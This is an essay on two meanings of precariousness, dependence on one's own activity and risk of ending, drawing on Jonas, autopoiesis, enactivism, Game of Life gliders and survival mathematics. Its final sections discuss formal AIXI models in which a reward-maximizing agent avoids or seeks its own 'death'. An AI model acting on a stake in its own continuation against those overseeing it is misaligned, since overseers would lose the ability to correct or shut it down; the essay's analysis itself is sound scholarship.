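# Two meanings of precariousness: depending on one's own activity and being at risk of ending

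## Why existence that must be kept up is thought to matter

Precariousness, in the philosophy of biology and mind, is the insecure existence of a system that can stop existing. Unlike a stone, which lasts without doing anything, a bacterium lasts only as long as it keeps taking in food, rebuilding its parts and expelling waste. Once this activity stops for good, the bacterium soon ceases to exist, leaving only the chemicals that made it up.

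Some philosophers think this difference explains why the bacterium has stakes and the stone does not. By this they mean that outcomes can be better or worse for the bacterium itself, and not only for those who use or observe it. A dent is bad for a car's owner, but few people would say it is bad for the car.

The claim bears on machines as well as organisms, because engineers can keep a machine going from outside, and can often reset it, copy it or restore it after a failure. Deciding whether such a machine is precarious first requires settling what the word means, because it covers two different ideas and people who use it often switch between them without saying so.

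### Jonas on metabolism and purpose

The argument comes from the German-born philosopher Hans Jonas (1903–1993), a former student of Martin Heidegger. An early version appears in his letters to his wife, *Didactic Letters to Lore Jonas, 1944*. He wrote that the duration of a particle of lifeless matter "is mere continuance", whereas the identity of a living being is "its own incessant production".

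Jonas returned to the contrast in a 1991 lecture, "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality" (translated into Portuguese as *O fardo e a benção da mortalidade*, 2009). He said that an ordinary physical thing, such as a proton, a stone or a planet, stays what it is simply by being there. Its existence now is reason enough for its existence later. Calling a gem the same gem as yesterday means that it still consists of the same elementary parts.

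That test gives the wrong result for an organism. If a biologist inspected an animal twice, a long time apart, and found exactly the same parts, the biologist would conclude that it had died shortly after the first inspection, not that it had kept its identity especially well. A living body stays the same individual by replacing its matter, so it depends on a steady supply of new matter but not on any particular piece of it.

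Jonas took this exchange of matter with the surroundings, called metabolism, to be the defining property of life. He meant that an organism's existence consists in this activity, so the organism stops existing when the activity stops. A car also needs fuel, but it is still a car when its tank is empty.

*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) quotes a passage in which Jonas located the beginning of teleology (the directedness of a thing toward an end) at the point where continued identity is "not assured by mere inertial persistence of a substance" and something has to be done to secure it. The reasoning is roughly that if a thing exists only because of what it does, some of the things it might do will keep it in existence and others will not. It can therefore succeed or fail without anyone outside setting the standard. Metabolism is the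 first case because it is the simplest activity with this property.

Barandiaran and Egbert compare a bacterium with a planet and with an artifact. It makes sense to say that a bacterium failed to move up a sugar gradient, but little sense to say that a planet failed to follow its orbit. An artifact such as a coffee machine can also fail, but what counts as failure depends on its designer, its users and the setting, so the same object may be broken for one purpose and good for another. If the argument works, the standard for the bacterium comes from the conditions under which it exists.

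Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, distinguish two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that an organism is the purpose of its own self-production, in the sense that the parts and the whole keep producing each other. The second is that this purpose is in some way apparent to the organism, so that it has a concerned point of view. Metabolism supports the first claim much more directly than the second. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo has argued that the second also requires adaptivity, a system's capacity to register that its condition is improving or worsening and to act on that before it fails.

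Philosophers also disagree about the evidence. Jonas held that no analysis of the physical record alone would reveal the inner side of life, and that "life can be known only by life". The philosopher Renaud Barbaras objected that Jonas was therefore projecting human experience onto a chemical process. Hverven and Netland reply that Jonas began with a purely external description of metabolism only to show that it leaves out something decisive, which people know from their own bodily experience of being alive. This reply may show that Jonas was consistent, but it is little help to someone who wants to know whether anything matters to an unfamiliar system. A description of how the system is organized looks more promising for that purpose.

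### From Jonas to the enactive approach

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela supplied such a description in the early 1970s, independently of Jonas. Their term was autopoiesis, or self-production. *Autopoiesis and Cognition* defines an autopoietic machine as a network of processes that produce components, which continually regenerate the network and make it a distinct unit in space. A car is not autopoietic, because processes in a factory produced its parts, not the processes that go on in the car. Nor is a crystal, because it is defined by a spatial arrangement that can persist without ongoing processes. An autopoietic system cannot persist that way, because "if the processes stop, the relations of production vanish".

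This closely resembles Jonas's view, but Maturana and Varela drew the opposite conclusion about purpose. They argued that purposes and functions belong to an observer's description of a machine and never to its organization, and that this is as true of living machines as of cars. They intended the concept of self-production to make talk of purpose unnecessary.

Varela later took the opposite view. In *Life after Kant*, Weber and Varela (2002) combined the biological theory with Jonas's philosophy and argued that a system that produces its own identity thereby has a basic purpose, which is to maintain that identity. From this they derived a second purpose, which is to give meaning to its surroundings. Sugar, for example, becomes food only when there is a bacterium whose continued existence depends on using it.

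Their paper became a main source for the enactive approach, a program in cognitive science that Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch had launched in 1991 with *The Embodied Mind*. The approach's central idea is that minds grow out of the activity by which living things maintain themselves. Thompson and Di Paolo have done much of the later work. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism*, writers in this tradition now think that self-production, as originally conceived, may be necessary for important forms of cognition but is not sufficient.

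Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, do not accept the step that Varela took. They point out that Maturana and the enactivists start from the same circular organization and reach incompatible conclusions, so circularity alone cannot justify talk of purpose. Their test case is a candle flame, which burns only while certain gases are available. Oxygen, unlike argon, makes a difference to its survival, yet nobody thinks that the flame seeks oxygen or that oxygen is valuable to it. Like the bacterium, the flame lasts only as long as some process continues. If the bacterium has something at stake and the flame does not, the contrast with the stone cannot fully explain why.

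### The cell as a closed network

Di Paolo and Thompson describe the cell's organization in detail using a procedure that an investigator could in principle carry out on any system. A process is anything happening that the investigator can pick out and intervene on, such as a chemical reaction or the control of a room's temperature. The investigator disturbs one process and watches what happens to the others.

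Disturbing one process can change another without stopping it. In an air-conditioned laboratory, an example Di Paolo and Thompson use in *The Enactive Approach*, turning the thermostat changes the temperature at which the room settles, but the temperature is still regulated. Unplugging the air conditioning ends the regulation, so only this second intervention reveals an enabling relation, in which one process stops if another is gone. The investigator can record this relation as an arrow from the enabling process to the dependent one.

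A network is operationally closed when every process in it is enabled by at least one other process in the network and enables at least one other in turn. If A → B means "A enables B", then a set of processes N is closed when, for every process p in N, there is some q in N with q → p and some r in N with p → r. Since q and r may be the same process, two processes that enable each other are enough.

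A living cell contains such a loop:

- The membrane enables the metabolism. It holds the catalysts together, and without it they would diffuse away and the reactions inside would run at a very different rate or not at all.
- The metabolism enables the membrane. It produces the components that repair it, and the membrane does not last without repair.

A closed network can still depend on things outside it. Plants need sunlight, but the sun does not need plants, so the sun supports the network without being part of it. A cell also constantly takes in matter and energy. Di Paolo and Thompson maintain that the loop does not depend on the investigator's interests. Someone who chose to study the reactions and ignore the membrane would miss the loop, but it would still exist.

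Closure is fairly easy to achieve, however. A cellular automaton is a grid of squares in which the state of each square depends on the states of its neighbors. When the grid settles into equilibrium, each square's steady state depends on the others, and the dependencies form a closed network. Hardly anyone would say that the grid has something to lose. Di Paolo and Thompson treat such cases as trivial and exclude them by requiring that the network be precarious as well as closed. Self-production may already contain part of this requirement, since Bich and Arnellos argue in *Autopoiesis Autonomy and Organizational Biology* that autopoiesis necessarily involves intrinsic instability.

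The cell also regulates itself. Regulation here means that a system changes its own states, or its relation to its surroundings, so as to keep going. The cell changes its own states by repairing its membrane and its relation to its surroundings by swimming toward sugar. The air conditioner regulates room temperature, but this does not count as regulation in this sense because the temperature does nothing to keep the air conditioner running.

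When a cell's membrane tears, catalysts leak out, the reactions slow, and the cell makes fewer of the components that would have closed the tear. Left alone, the damage gets worse until the loop between membrane and metabolism breaks down. A scratch on a stone starts no such process. This contrast motivates the claim that a tear is bad for the cell and a scratch is not bad for the stone. The claim's appeal is easy to see, but it is harder to tell whether the tear is supposed to be bad because the membrane and the metabolism would each stop without the other, or because the cell is in danger.

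### One word for two ideas

Writers in this tradition appeal to both features under the name "precariousness". When Di Paolo and Thompson introduce it as a technical term, they mean that a process in the network "will stop or run down" without the network's support. This is true even of a healthy cell in a warm dish of nutrients that is unlikely to die soon. They later connect basic cognition with the need to maintain an identity "constantly facing the possibility of disintegration". This sounds much more like a description of a threat than a restatement of the definition, though it could be read as either.

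Weber and Varela also combine the two meanings. They quote Jonas's view that the existence of organisms "is their own achievement", which concerns where that existence comes from, and they describe an organism as a precarious existence, always menaced by the need to avoid perishing. Barandiaran and Egbert use the word in yet another way in their computer model of a simple metabolism, where the "precarious region" is the set of conditions in which the system tends to die unless its environment changes. A system that is doing well is outside that region, although its processes depend on one another just as much.

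In his 1991 lecture, Jonas connected an organism's dependence on its own activity to its risk of ending. He argued that an organism stops existing if its activity stops, and that because this activity also needs an environment that may not support it, the organism is in danger of ceasing to exist from the beginning. The argument relies on a separate premise, that the environment can fail. This premise is very safe for wild organisms, but people can do a great deal to change how often the environment fails.

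The two ideas therefore need separate names:

- **Self-dependence**: the system, or a process in it, would stop if the system's own activity stopped.
- **Termination risk**: the probability that the system ends within a stated period, given everything that protects it.

A system is self-dependent if it would end if its own activity stopped, even if that activity is unlikely ever to stop. Termination risk is the probability that the system will end, and it has a definite value only once the length of the period and the system's protection are specified.

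One can often ignore the difference between the two meanings for organisms, but not for machines, because engineered persistence is so common. Operators supply the power, technicians replace failing parts, a duplicate takes over when the original breaks down, and software restarts itself after a crash. These measures are meant to make the machine less likely to end. Whether they also change what would happen if the machine's own activity stopped may depend on the kind of help. Resettability, the ability of an outside party to return a system to an earlier state or start it again after it has ended, also complicates what "ending" means. If a crash destroys one running process (a particular physical run of the system) and an operator starts another from a stored state, such as a file of its memory, it is unclear whether the thing that was at risk has survived.

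Di Paolo and Thompson remark that a full model of autonomy may require a material system with precarious, closed processes, and that computers do not typically work this way. Someone might conclude that nothing matters to a computer because nothing it does maintains its own circuits and power supply. This reason concerns self-dependence, so it would apply however well people looked after the machine. Another possible reason is that the operators can always restore the computer, but this concerns termination risk and would weaken if the operators became careless.

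## Precariousness as dependence on the system's own activity

Di Paolo and Thompson define a process as precarious if it stops or runs down without the support of its closed network. Precariousness in this sense is a kind of self-dependence. They call a system autonomous if it is both closed and precarious, whereas Varela's 1979 formal definition of autonomy required only closure.

The definition needs a time limit, which they do not give. They concede that every material process is precarious "if we wait long enough", since stones weather and steel rusts. A cell membrane differs because it fails much sooner without repair than with it. "Stop" in the definition therefore has to mean something like "stop well before it would have stopped with the network in place".

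### Why closure is not enough

Their example of trivial closure, a cellular automaton in equilibrium, is harder to exclude than they suggest. In John Conway's Game of Life, every square is on or off. At each step, an on square stays on if two or three of its eight neighbors are on, and an off square turns on if exactly three are. All other squares are then off. Each square in a two-by-two block of on squares has three on neighbors, so none of the four ever changes. In *Biological Organisation and Viability*, Gaul (2025) draws the block's processes as a graph of dependencies, much as one would for a living cell.

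The block seems to pass the precariousness test, although it ought to fail. If three of its squares go off, the fourth has no on neighbors and goes off at the next step, so its staying on depends on the network. The block also repairs itself, since a single missing square has three on neighbors and comes back on at the next step. The fourth square still exists after it goes off, and the rule still applies to it, but the closed network consisted of squares keeping one another on, and that process has stopped. Excluding the block requires a principle about which processes to count, and the definition does not include one.

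### Processes that could survive without the network

Di Paolo and Thompson argue that the precariousness condition is needed even when every process in the network depends on another, because an enabling relation holds only in given circumstances and the investigator may not have found all of them. A process enabled by several others may need all of them or only some. Something outside the network may also be able to sustain it. If the process continues on external support alone after the rest of the network disappears, it is not precarious, however many processes in the network enabled it.

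An imaginary and very simple cell shows how this works. It has three processes:

- Containment: the membrane keeps the catalysts together.
- Reactions: the catalysts turn nutrients into building blocks.
- Assembly: the building blocks join into patches that repair the membrane.

Containment enables the reactions, the reactions enable assembly, and assembly enables containment, so the network is closed. To test whether the reactions are precarious, an investigator removes containment and assembly but leaves the surroundings unchanged. The catalysts drift apart and the reactions stop. Tested the same way, assembly runs out of building blocks, and containment fails because nothing patches the membrane's leaks. All three processes are therefore precarious. The cell's need for nutrients does not change this result, because nutrients without catalysts do not keep any of the processes going.

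Now suppose an experimenter sets up a drip that delivers finished building blocks. The drip can replace one link, from the reactions to assembly.

| Process | What enables it in the network | Network removed, no drip | Network removed, drip running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Assembly | Stops | Stops |
| Reactions | Containment | Stop | Stop |
| Assembly | Reactions | Stops | Continues |

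With the drip running, assembly is no longer precarious, but the other two processes still are. The cell as a whole therefore counts as precarious only if some of its processes can fail to be. Di Paolo and Thompson define the condition for a single process and then describe all the processes of an autonomous system as precarious, so they probably require it of every process, in which case the drip alone would end the cell's autonomy.

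The drip can also break the closure. If the investigator redraws the arrows while it is running, stopping the reactions no longer stops assembly, so the arrow between them disappears and the loop is no longer closed. The precariousness condition makes a difference mainly when the investigator draws the arrows under one set of circumstances and tests the system under another.

A drip on standby, which starts only when building blocks run short, is a harder case because whether assembly is precarious depends on which version of the definition is used. In her doctoral thesis *Every body's gotta eat*, the philosopher Kathryn Nave (2022) quotes an earlier version by Hanne De Jaegher and Di Paolo (2007), in which isolated processes would tend to run down "under otherwise equal physical conditions". Holding conditions equal means leaving the drip off, so assembly counts as precarious. Di Paolo and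 Thompson instead ask whether a process could exist in the circumstances that the network's absence creates. Those circumstances include a running drip, so assembly does not count as precarious under their version.

The two versions give the same result for almost any wild bacterium but different results for a machine with a backup power supply. Under the later version, oddly, a standby drip that never starts changes whether one of the cell's processes is precarious, even though it changes nothing that happens in the cell. Anyone who bases stakes on this kind of precariousness has to accept that idle equipment nearby could remove some of those stakes.

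### Parts, wholes and regulation

The term "self-dependence" covers several claims, and writers often shift between them. One is that a component process depends on the network. Di Paolo and Thompson's definition requires this, as does De Jaegher and Di Paolo's. Another is that the whole system depends on its own activity, which Jonas held about organisms and Maturana and Varela held about autopoietic machines. A further claim is that the whole system depends on its regulation, so that it would end if it kept working but stopped adjusting itself or its relation to its surroundings.

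The cell with the drip shows that the claim about the whole can hold when the claim about the parts does not. The cell depends on its own activity, and it no longer exists once its membrane has failed and its reactions have stopped. Even then, one of its processes may continue in the dish, assembling the delivered building blocks into patches.

Di Paolo and Thompson write that an autonomous system "is always decaying" because its processes are precarious. Here they move from a property of the processes to a claim about the whole system. They describe the network as a double negation, in which each process tends to stop and the others prevent it. This describes a cell well, since its proteins and membranes degrade all the time. But constant decay does not follow from the definition of precariousness, which concerns only what would happen if the network were absent. A process could run without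 wear for as long as the others ran, and stop as soon as they stopped.

*Life as Plasmas* (2026) applies a distinction between activity and regulation drawn by the philosopher and psychologist Mark Bickhard. A candle flame has simple self-maintenance, since it sustains its own combustion but cannot change what it does to find better conditions. A bacterium has recursive self-maintenance, since it switches between processes as its surroundings change. For example, it senses a chemical gradient, tumbles and sets off in a new direction.

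Even a bacterium depends more on its own metabolic activity than on regulation. Di Paolo and Thompson report that in some bacteria, one usable nutrient prevents chemotaxis (swimming along a chemical gradient) toward all the other attractants studied. A well-fed cell can apparently stop steering this way while its metabolism continues, so it needs metabolism all the time but needs to steer only when food is short. This fits their definition of precariousness, which leaves out regulation. They treat adaptivity as a further ability that only some autonomous systems have.

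### The glider and what its definition fixes

*The theoretical foundations of enaction* (Beer and Di Paolo, 2023) provides the principle needed for the two-by-two block. It distinguishes systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility by which aspects of a system are hardwired in its definition and which emerge from the rest. Only the aspects that emerge can fall apart without upkeep.

They illustrate each kind with a glider, a pattern of five switched-on squares in the Game of Life that shifts one square diagonally every four steps. The squares themselves stay put, turning on and off in an order that keeps recreating the same shape a little further along.

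Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, in *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, worked out the glider's organization in full. In their analysis, a process is the rule turning one square on or off, or keeping it on or off, given its neighbors. They traced which results feed into which later processes and found 352 processes with 5,912 dependency links. Thirty-two of the processes enable no further processes. These correspond to waste the glider sheds as it moves, so they lie outside the closed network.

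Systemic fragility is a property of the glider as a whole. Beer and colleagues explain that a system can be precarious in this way only if its identity emerges from an underlying substrate, into which it can decay when it loses its integrity. For the glider, the substrate is the grid with its rule. The game's definition specifies the grid and the rule, but not gliders.

Beer and colleagues also measured how easily the glider is destroyed. They took the 78 squares that make up the glider and its surroundings two layers deep, and sorted all 2⁷⁸ arrangements of on and off. Of the arrangements that contain a glider, only about one in 786 leaves it intact at the next step. This figure weights every arrangement equally, so it is not the glider's chance of surviving in any particular grid. On an otherwise empty grid, a glider goes on forever. The figure also depends on what counts as survival. Beer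 and colleagues treat any disruption of the organization as the end of the glider, and they note that the boundary between survival and destruction would move if a glider that re-formed immediately counted as having survived.

Processual fragility concerns the component processes, which are also the subject of Di Paolo and Thompson's definition. Distinguishing hardwired from emergent aspects resolves the problem with the block. A particular square turns on because the glider has turned on three squares next to it, and this event would not happen without the glider. The rule that turns squares on applies everywhere, with or without gliders. Whether the process can run down therefore depends on whether "process" means the event or the rule.

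Thermodynamic fragility presumably concerns energy and matter. The rules of the ordinary Game of Life fix everything relevant to it, since updating a square uses up no resource and squares never wear out. A glider could be fragile in this way only if someone changed the game so that its processes needed fuel. A living cell seems to be fragile in all three ways, which helps explain why biologists rarely need to separate them.

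### Can a program be precarious?

Di Paolo and Thompson think that a program can model precariousness but never fully capture it. They are arguing against functionalism, the view that something is a mind because of what its parts do and how they are connected, whatever they are made of. On that view, a program with the right structure should have everything a mind needs. Di Paolo had already written in a note to *Extended Life* (2008) that precariousness is where the enactive approach departs most clearly from functionalism, because precariousness is an inescapable aspect of materiality, and that life without it would be "indifferent permanence".

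The disagreement is easiest to see with a decay function, a line of code that makes a quantity shrink unless something replenishes it. Let *x* be the strength of a simulated membrane and *r* the repair it receives at each step:

*x*(next) = 0.9 × *x*(now) + *r*

With *r* = 10, the strength stays at 100. If the simulated metabolism stops and *r* falls to 0, the strength drops to about 35 after ten steps. The variable runs down without the network, as the definition requires. But the factor 0.9 and the line of code that applies it do not wear out, and the memory chip that stores *x* is in no worse condition when *x* is low. Di Paolo and Thompson compare the program to a model of a river, which is not a river. They argue that in a truly autonomous system, whatever played the roles of the factor, the code and the chip would itself be precarious.

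As an argument about descriptions, this proves too much, because a chemist's description of how an enzyme breaks down also uses a rate constant that never changes, and the enzyme is still precarious. Precariousness also can't extend to every level of an organism, since cells rely on atoms that they do nothing to maintain. Upkeep must stop mattering at some level, and the argument does not show why that level should lie below a cell's molecules but not below a glider's squares.

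A functionalist can also accept the point about upkeep and restate it in terms of what parts do and how they are connected: every working part wears out unless the other parts renew it. This could be true of a metal machine. Di Paolo and Thompson deny that precariousness is a positive property that could have a functional role, but engineers routinely include rates of wear and failure when they describe how a device works.

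The argument is much stronger against programs that take a system's existence as given and add the conditions for its death separately. McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer (2026), in *Matters of life and death in computational cell biology*, point out that biologists generally simulate cells this way. In one simulation of the bacterium *E. coli* under antibiotics, a cell dies when a hole in its membrane passes a set size. If a programmer deleted that condition, nothing else in the model would make the cell stop being a cell. McShaffrey and colleagues call such limits extrinsic, and call limits intrinsic when they arise from the way a system maintains itself. A glider's limits are intrinsic, and no line of code sets when it dies.

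Some recent software is closer to the glider than to the simulated bacterium. *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026) studies neural cellular automata, in which the cells of a grid all follow the same learned update rule and together grow into a stable pattern. The cells take on different roles as the pattern develops. They need the surrounding pattern to keep those roles, and the pattern lasts only while the cells contribute to it. The paper calls this an "empirical analogue" of precariousness, which seems about right. The cells and the pattern do depend on each other, but the pattern does nothing to maintain the update rule or the computer that applies it.

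Di Paolo and Thompson therefore need the further premise that whatever carries out the processes must also be precarious. Their remark that computers do not typically work this way comes close to this premise, though "typically" allows for a machine that does. The premise would rule out ordinary software without ruling out everything artificial, but it needs its own defense.

### Nave's objection

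Nave, who also wrote *A Drive to Survive* (2025), provides much of that defense, although she begins by rejecting the definition. Her counterexample is a robot that plays swingball, a garden game in which players hit a ball tethered to a pole. The ball slows to a stop unless the robot hits it, and the robot only hits when the ball swings past. The two processes therefore meet the definition of autonomy, because they form a closed network in which each stops without the other. A robot that adjusted its stroke to the wind would even appear adaptive. Nave thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the robot and its ball have goals.

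There is more evidence that the definition is too broad. Nave cites work by the philosophers of biology Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and Leonardo Bich, according to which tornadoes, convection rolls and the water cycle also meet it. *Motility at the origin of life* (2013) reviews an argument that simple chemical patterns sustained by a flow of energy or matter share many properties of organisms, and it treats such patterns as both precarious and individual. The breadth suits that paper's aim of finding something lifelike that could have come before cells, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use precariousness to identify systems with purposes. *A Matter of Time* (2026) makes a related criticism of accounts of agency based on stability alone. A flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably, but the standards for their persistence have different origins.

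Nave finds two differences between the swingball pair and an organism. Neither the hitting nor the swinging helps secure the electricity both rely on, whereas an organism finds its own food. The robot and the ball also continue to exist when the game stops. Only their activity depends on the flow of energy, and she regards this dependence as trivial because it is true of every process.

She makes the same point about the control center of Britain's electricity grid, which keeps the network at 400 kilovolts and runs on electricity from that network. If it failed badly enough, its backup generators would eventually run out and it would stop. It depends on its own regulation, so in that respect it resembles an organism more than the swingball robot does. But the center's wires and transistors would remain intact, and it could resume work once power returned. She argues that a living cell depends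 on its activity to exist, not just to keep operating. A cell without energy loses the membrane and enzymes it would need to start again.

The definition misses this, in her view, because it covers only processes and takes for granted the structures that carry them out. She replaces it with closure of constraints, an idea that she takes from Moreno, Mossio and Maël Montévil. A constraint is something that shapes a process without being changed by it over the time the process takes. An enzyme is a constraint on the reaction it speeds up, because it comes out of the reaction unchanged. Over a longer period the enzyme degrades and the cell has to make a new one, so it is also a product. A set of constraints C is closed if, for each constraint in C:

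1. it depends directly on at least one other constraint in C, and
2. at least one other constraint in C depends on it.

This has the same form as operational closure, with constraints in place of processes, but it gives different results. Nave imagines a digging machine that cuts a channel through loose soil. Water running down the channel turns a wheel that powers the digger. The channel keeps collapsing, and the digger has to dig it again. The channel is a precarious constraint that helps to maintain itself. But the digger and the wheel are also constraints, and nothing in the arrangement rebuilds them, so the arrangement does not have closure.

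Suppose the catalysts in the imaginary cell with three processes are specks of platinum that never wear out. They still drift away if the membrane fails, so all three processes remain precarious and the network remains closed. But the cell does not make its catalysts, so its constraints are not closed.

Di Paolo and Thompson could reply that their definition also covers structures, if the upkeep of a structure counts as a slow process. They themselves call the membrane a precarious process. Nave accepts that structures in organisms are slow processes, but the definition doesn't require an investigator to include them. Someone can draw the arrows between hitting and swinging, leave the robot's arm out of the diagram, and get a closed and precarious network. Nave's account adds the requirement that the system regenerate any constraint that channels a flow between its parts, which rules out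 the swingball pair, the control center and the glider.

The requirement may also rule out too much. A mechanical heart valve channels blood between organs that depend on it, but the body does not regenerate the valve. Applied strictly, the requirement implies that a patient's constraints are no longer closed once the valve is implanted, although no one would say that the patient has become less of an agent. Di Paolo and Thompson allow for such cases by accepting that a body can incorporate artificial parts, such as neural prosthetics, into its closed network. Nave could say that closure comes in degrees, or that only most of the important constraints need to be closed, but then a machine that rebuilt some of its own parts would also have closure to some degree.

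Dormant organisms are a problem for the other half of her contrast. McShaffrey and colleagues note that some organisms can return from a state with almost no metabolic activity. Their structure survives, and they resume activity when conditions improve, much as the control center does when the power comes back. Nave lists such organisms among the border cases on which people may disagree. The dependence of structure on activity seems to be partly a matter of how long the structure can last without activity, which may be hours for an active bacterium and many years for a dried seed.

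## Precariousness as a real chance of ending

Unlike self-dependence, the other reading of precariousness concerns how much danger a system is in, and writers who have it in mind often call a system "mortal". That word can mean at least four things:

- Able to end: in some possible course of events, the system stops existing.
- Certain to end eventually: the system will stop existing at some time, though perhaps not soon.
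- Likely to end within a given time: the system's termination risk for that period is high.
- Unable to return: once the system has ended, it cannot exist again.

A system can be mortal in one of these senses and not in another. An atom of uranium-238 will almost certainly decay eventually, but it is very unlikely to decay this century because its half-life is about 4.5 billion years. A company can end and return, since an English court can restore a dissolved company to the register. The law then treats the company as if it had never been dissolved.

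### Jonas on being able to die and having to die

In his lecture "The Burden and Blessing of Mortality", Jonas distinguished two of these meanings. A mortal creature can die at any time, and eventually it must die. He linked the burden in his title to the constant possibility of death and the blessing to its eventual necessity.

When Jonas says that an organism "can die", he means more than that it can be broken. Every composite thing can end, since enough force will shatter even a diamond. An organism can also end because its own activity fails, so his "can die" combines being able to end with depending on one's own activity.

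Jonas argued that the possibility of death makes value possible. In his view, life affirms its own worth by clinging to itself, and a creature clings only to what it can lose. Mortality might then be the narrow gate through which value entered an otherwise indifferent universe. He offered this as speculation, and it relies only on the possibility of death. He once wrote that not-being will inevitably engulf the organism, but immediately added that mentioning inevitability went beyond the point at issue.

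In the second half of the lecture, Jonas discussed having to die, which he connected mainly with ageing. He noted that some animals do not age, and gave bony fish, sea anemones and bivalve molluscs as examples (the fish are a doubtful example, since some kinds age quickly). In species that do not age, he said, external causes are enough to make each individual's death certain within a time typical of the species. A creature can therefore be certain to die even if it has no built-in limit on its lifespan.

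His reasons for calling this certainty a blessing apply only to people, so they would not explain why anything matters to a bacterium. One is that deaths make room for newcomers who see the world afresh. The other is that a mind with limited room for memories could not go on forever without either losing its past or losing touch with the present.

Jonas's two meanings of precariousness both apply to every known organism, but the mathematics of survival shows that one does not imply the other. Gutierro Carrasco (2026), however, calls them inseparable in *La carga que nos hace sentir*.

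### Hazard rates and the chance of lasting

Let *T* be the time at which a system ends. Its survival probability *S*(*t*) is the chance that it lasts beyond time *t*. Its hazard rate *h*(*t*) measures how fast systems that have lasted until *t* are ending at that moment. Over a short interval Δ, the chance that such a system ends is about *h*(*t*) × Δ. The two quantities are related by

*S*(*t*) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ *h*(*u*) d*u*)

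If the hazard rate is a constant λ, the probability that the system survives past time *t* is *S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*). When λ is 0.001 per year, the system has roughly a one in a thousand chance of ending in any given year.

| Period | Chance of lasting | Chance of ending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 99.9% | 0.1% |
| 100 years | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 years | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 5,000 years | 0.7% | 99.3% |
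| 10,000 years | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The system never wears out, so after 5,000 years it is no more likely to end in the following year than it was at the start, but very few such systems last that long. Jonas's species that do not age are roughly like this, while an ageing animal's hazard rate rises as it gets older.

If the hazard rate instead starts at 0.001 per year and halves every year, its integral over all future time is about 0.00144, and the chance that the system ever ends is about 0.14%. The system could end at any moment, but it will probably last forever. No known physical system has protection that keeps improving like this, but the example shows that being able to end does not imply being certain to end.

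### What the number is relative to

The risk of ending depends on the surroundings as well as on the period. Jonas observed that civilization, mostly through medicine, has brought many external causes of death under control, so that more and more people in technologically developed societies reach the natural limit of life. These people depend on their metabolism as much as their ancestors did, but their risk of dying at thirty is much lower.

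Estimating the risk also requires choosing what counts as the same system. When a bacterium divides, the physical events don't determine whether the parent has ended or continues as one or both of the new cells. If division ends the parent, a bacterium growing in a rich broth often lasts less than an hour, and its termination risk over a day is close to 1. If the parent continues, its risk could be very low.

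Jonas raised a similar problem about people. He imagined biotechnology keeping a human body alive indefinitely, and thought someone would then have to clear out the mind's old contents from time to time, as one clears a computer. The person would lose their past and with it their real identity. On this view, a person could have a high termination risk even if their body had a very low one.

### Objective chances and estimates

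An observer's estimate of termination risk is a poor candidate for what gives a system stakes, because it depends on what the observer knows. Suppose a machine is running on a backup generator that is nearly out of fuel. The operator knows this but a visitor does not, so they will give different probabilities that the machine stops within the hour. If termination risk were just an observer's estimate, the machine would become more precarious when the visitor checked the fuel gauge.

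Objective chances are a problem in deterministic systems. The Game of Life has no randomness, so the complete state of the grid determines whether a glider will survive the next hundred steps. Given that state, its chance of surviving is either 0 or 1. The chance can be in between only if the description leaves something out, such as an object heading toward the glider. The same is true of an ordinary program, and of an organism if the laws of physics are deterministic.

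It is probably best to specify the kind of system, its protections and the kind of surroundings, and then ask what share of such systems would end within the period. That share doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs, but it does depend on how finely one describes the surroundings. In the definition of termination risk, "given everything that protects it" has to refer only to the protections, not to every fact about the world.

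A system's own estimate can also be badly wrong. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no computer could run exactly. At each step AIXI assigns probabilities to everything it might perceive next, and for technical reasons these can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues proposed that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying, where death means that it perceives nothing more and takes no more actions. The chance of death at a given step is then

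*L* = 1 − Σ *P*(percept | history so far, action)

where the sum covers every possible next percept. If the probabilities add up to 0.97, the chance of death at that step is 0.03. Because the calculation assumes that the agent has survived so far, *L* is a step-by-step version of a hazard rate.

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved that as the theoretical agent AIXI goes on acting, its estimate of its chance of dying falls toward zero, even if the true chance does not. AIXI only observes itself surviving, so it takes each dangerous step it survives as evidence that its world is safe. It can still believe that an action it never takes, such as jumping off a cliff, would kill it.

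Missing probability now looks less like a natural definition of death than it did in 2016. Hutter returned to the idea with Wyeth, and in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) they argue that one can just as naturally treat missing probability as ignorance, because some of the agent's hypotheses stop producing predictions. They know of no strong argument that missing probability tends to match a chance of death. The 2016 definition is still a consistent way to put death into a formal model, but it gives little reason to think that such an agent represents its own death this way.

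A chance of ending can still affect what an agent should do. In an example from Wyeth and Hutter, a safe action earns 1 point and a dangerous one earns 2 but has a one in two chance of ending everything. Points from successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so always acting safely is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. An agent that always chooses the dangerous action has a 1 in 1,024 chance of lasting ten steps. Because it has to survive each step to collect its points, always choosing that action is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3.

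### Endings that cannot be undone

The survival probability covers only the time up to the first ending, so it doesn't reflect whether the system can recover afterwards. Recovery can make the risk of ending permanently much lower than the risk of ending once. Suppose a system has a 10% chance of stopping each day and recovers by the next day from 99 out of 100 stoppages. Over 30 days, it has about a 96% chance of stopping at least once but only about a 3% chance of stopping for good.

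Martin and colleagues offered an equivalent definition that makes death permanent. The missing probability becomes the chance of entering a "death-state", which the agent never leaves and in which it earns a reward of zero. An agent that maximizes expected reward behaves the same way under either definition. Because death is worth zero, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death if all its other rewards are positive. If they are all negative, it seeks certain death, which is then the best outcome by its own measure.

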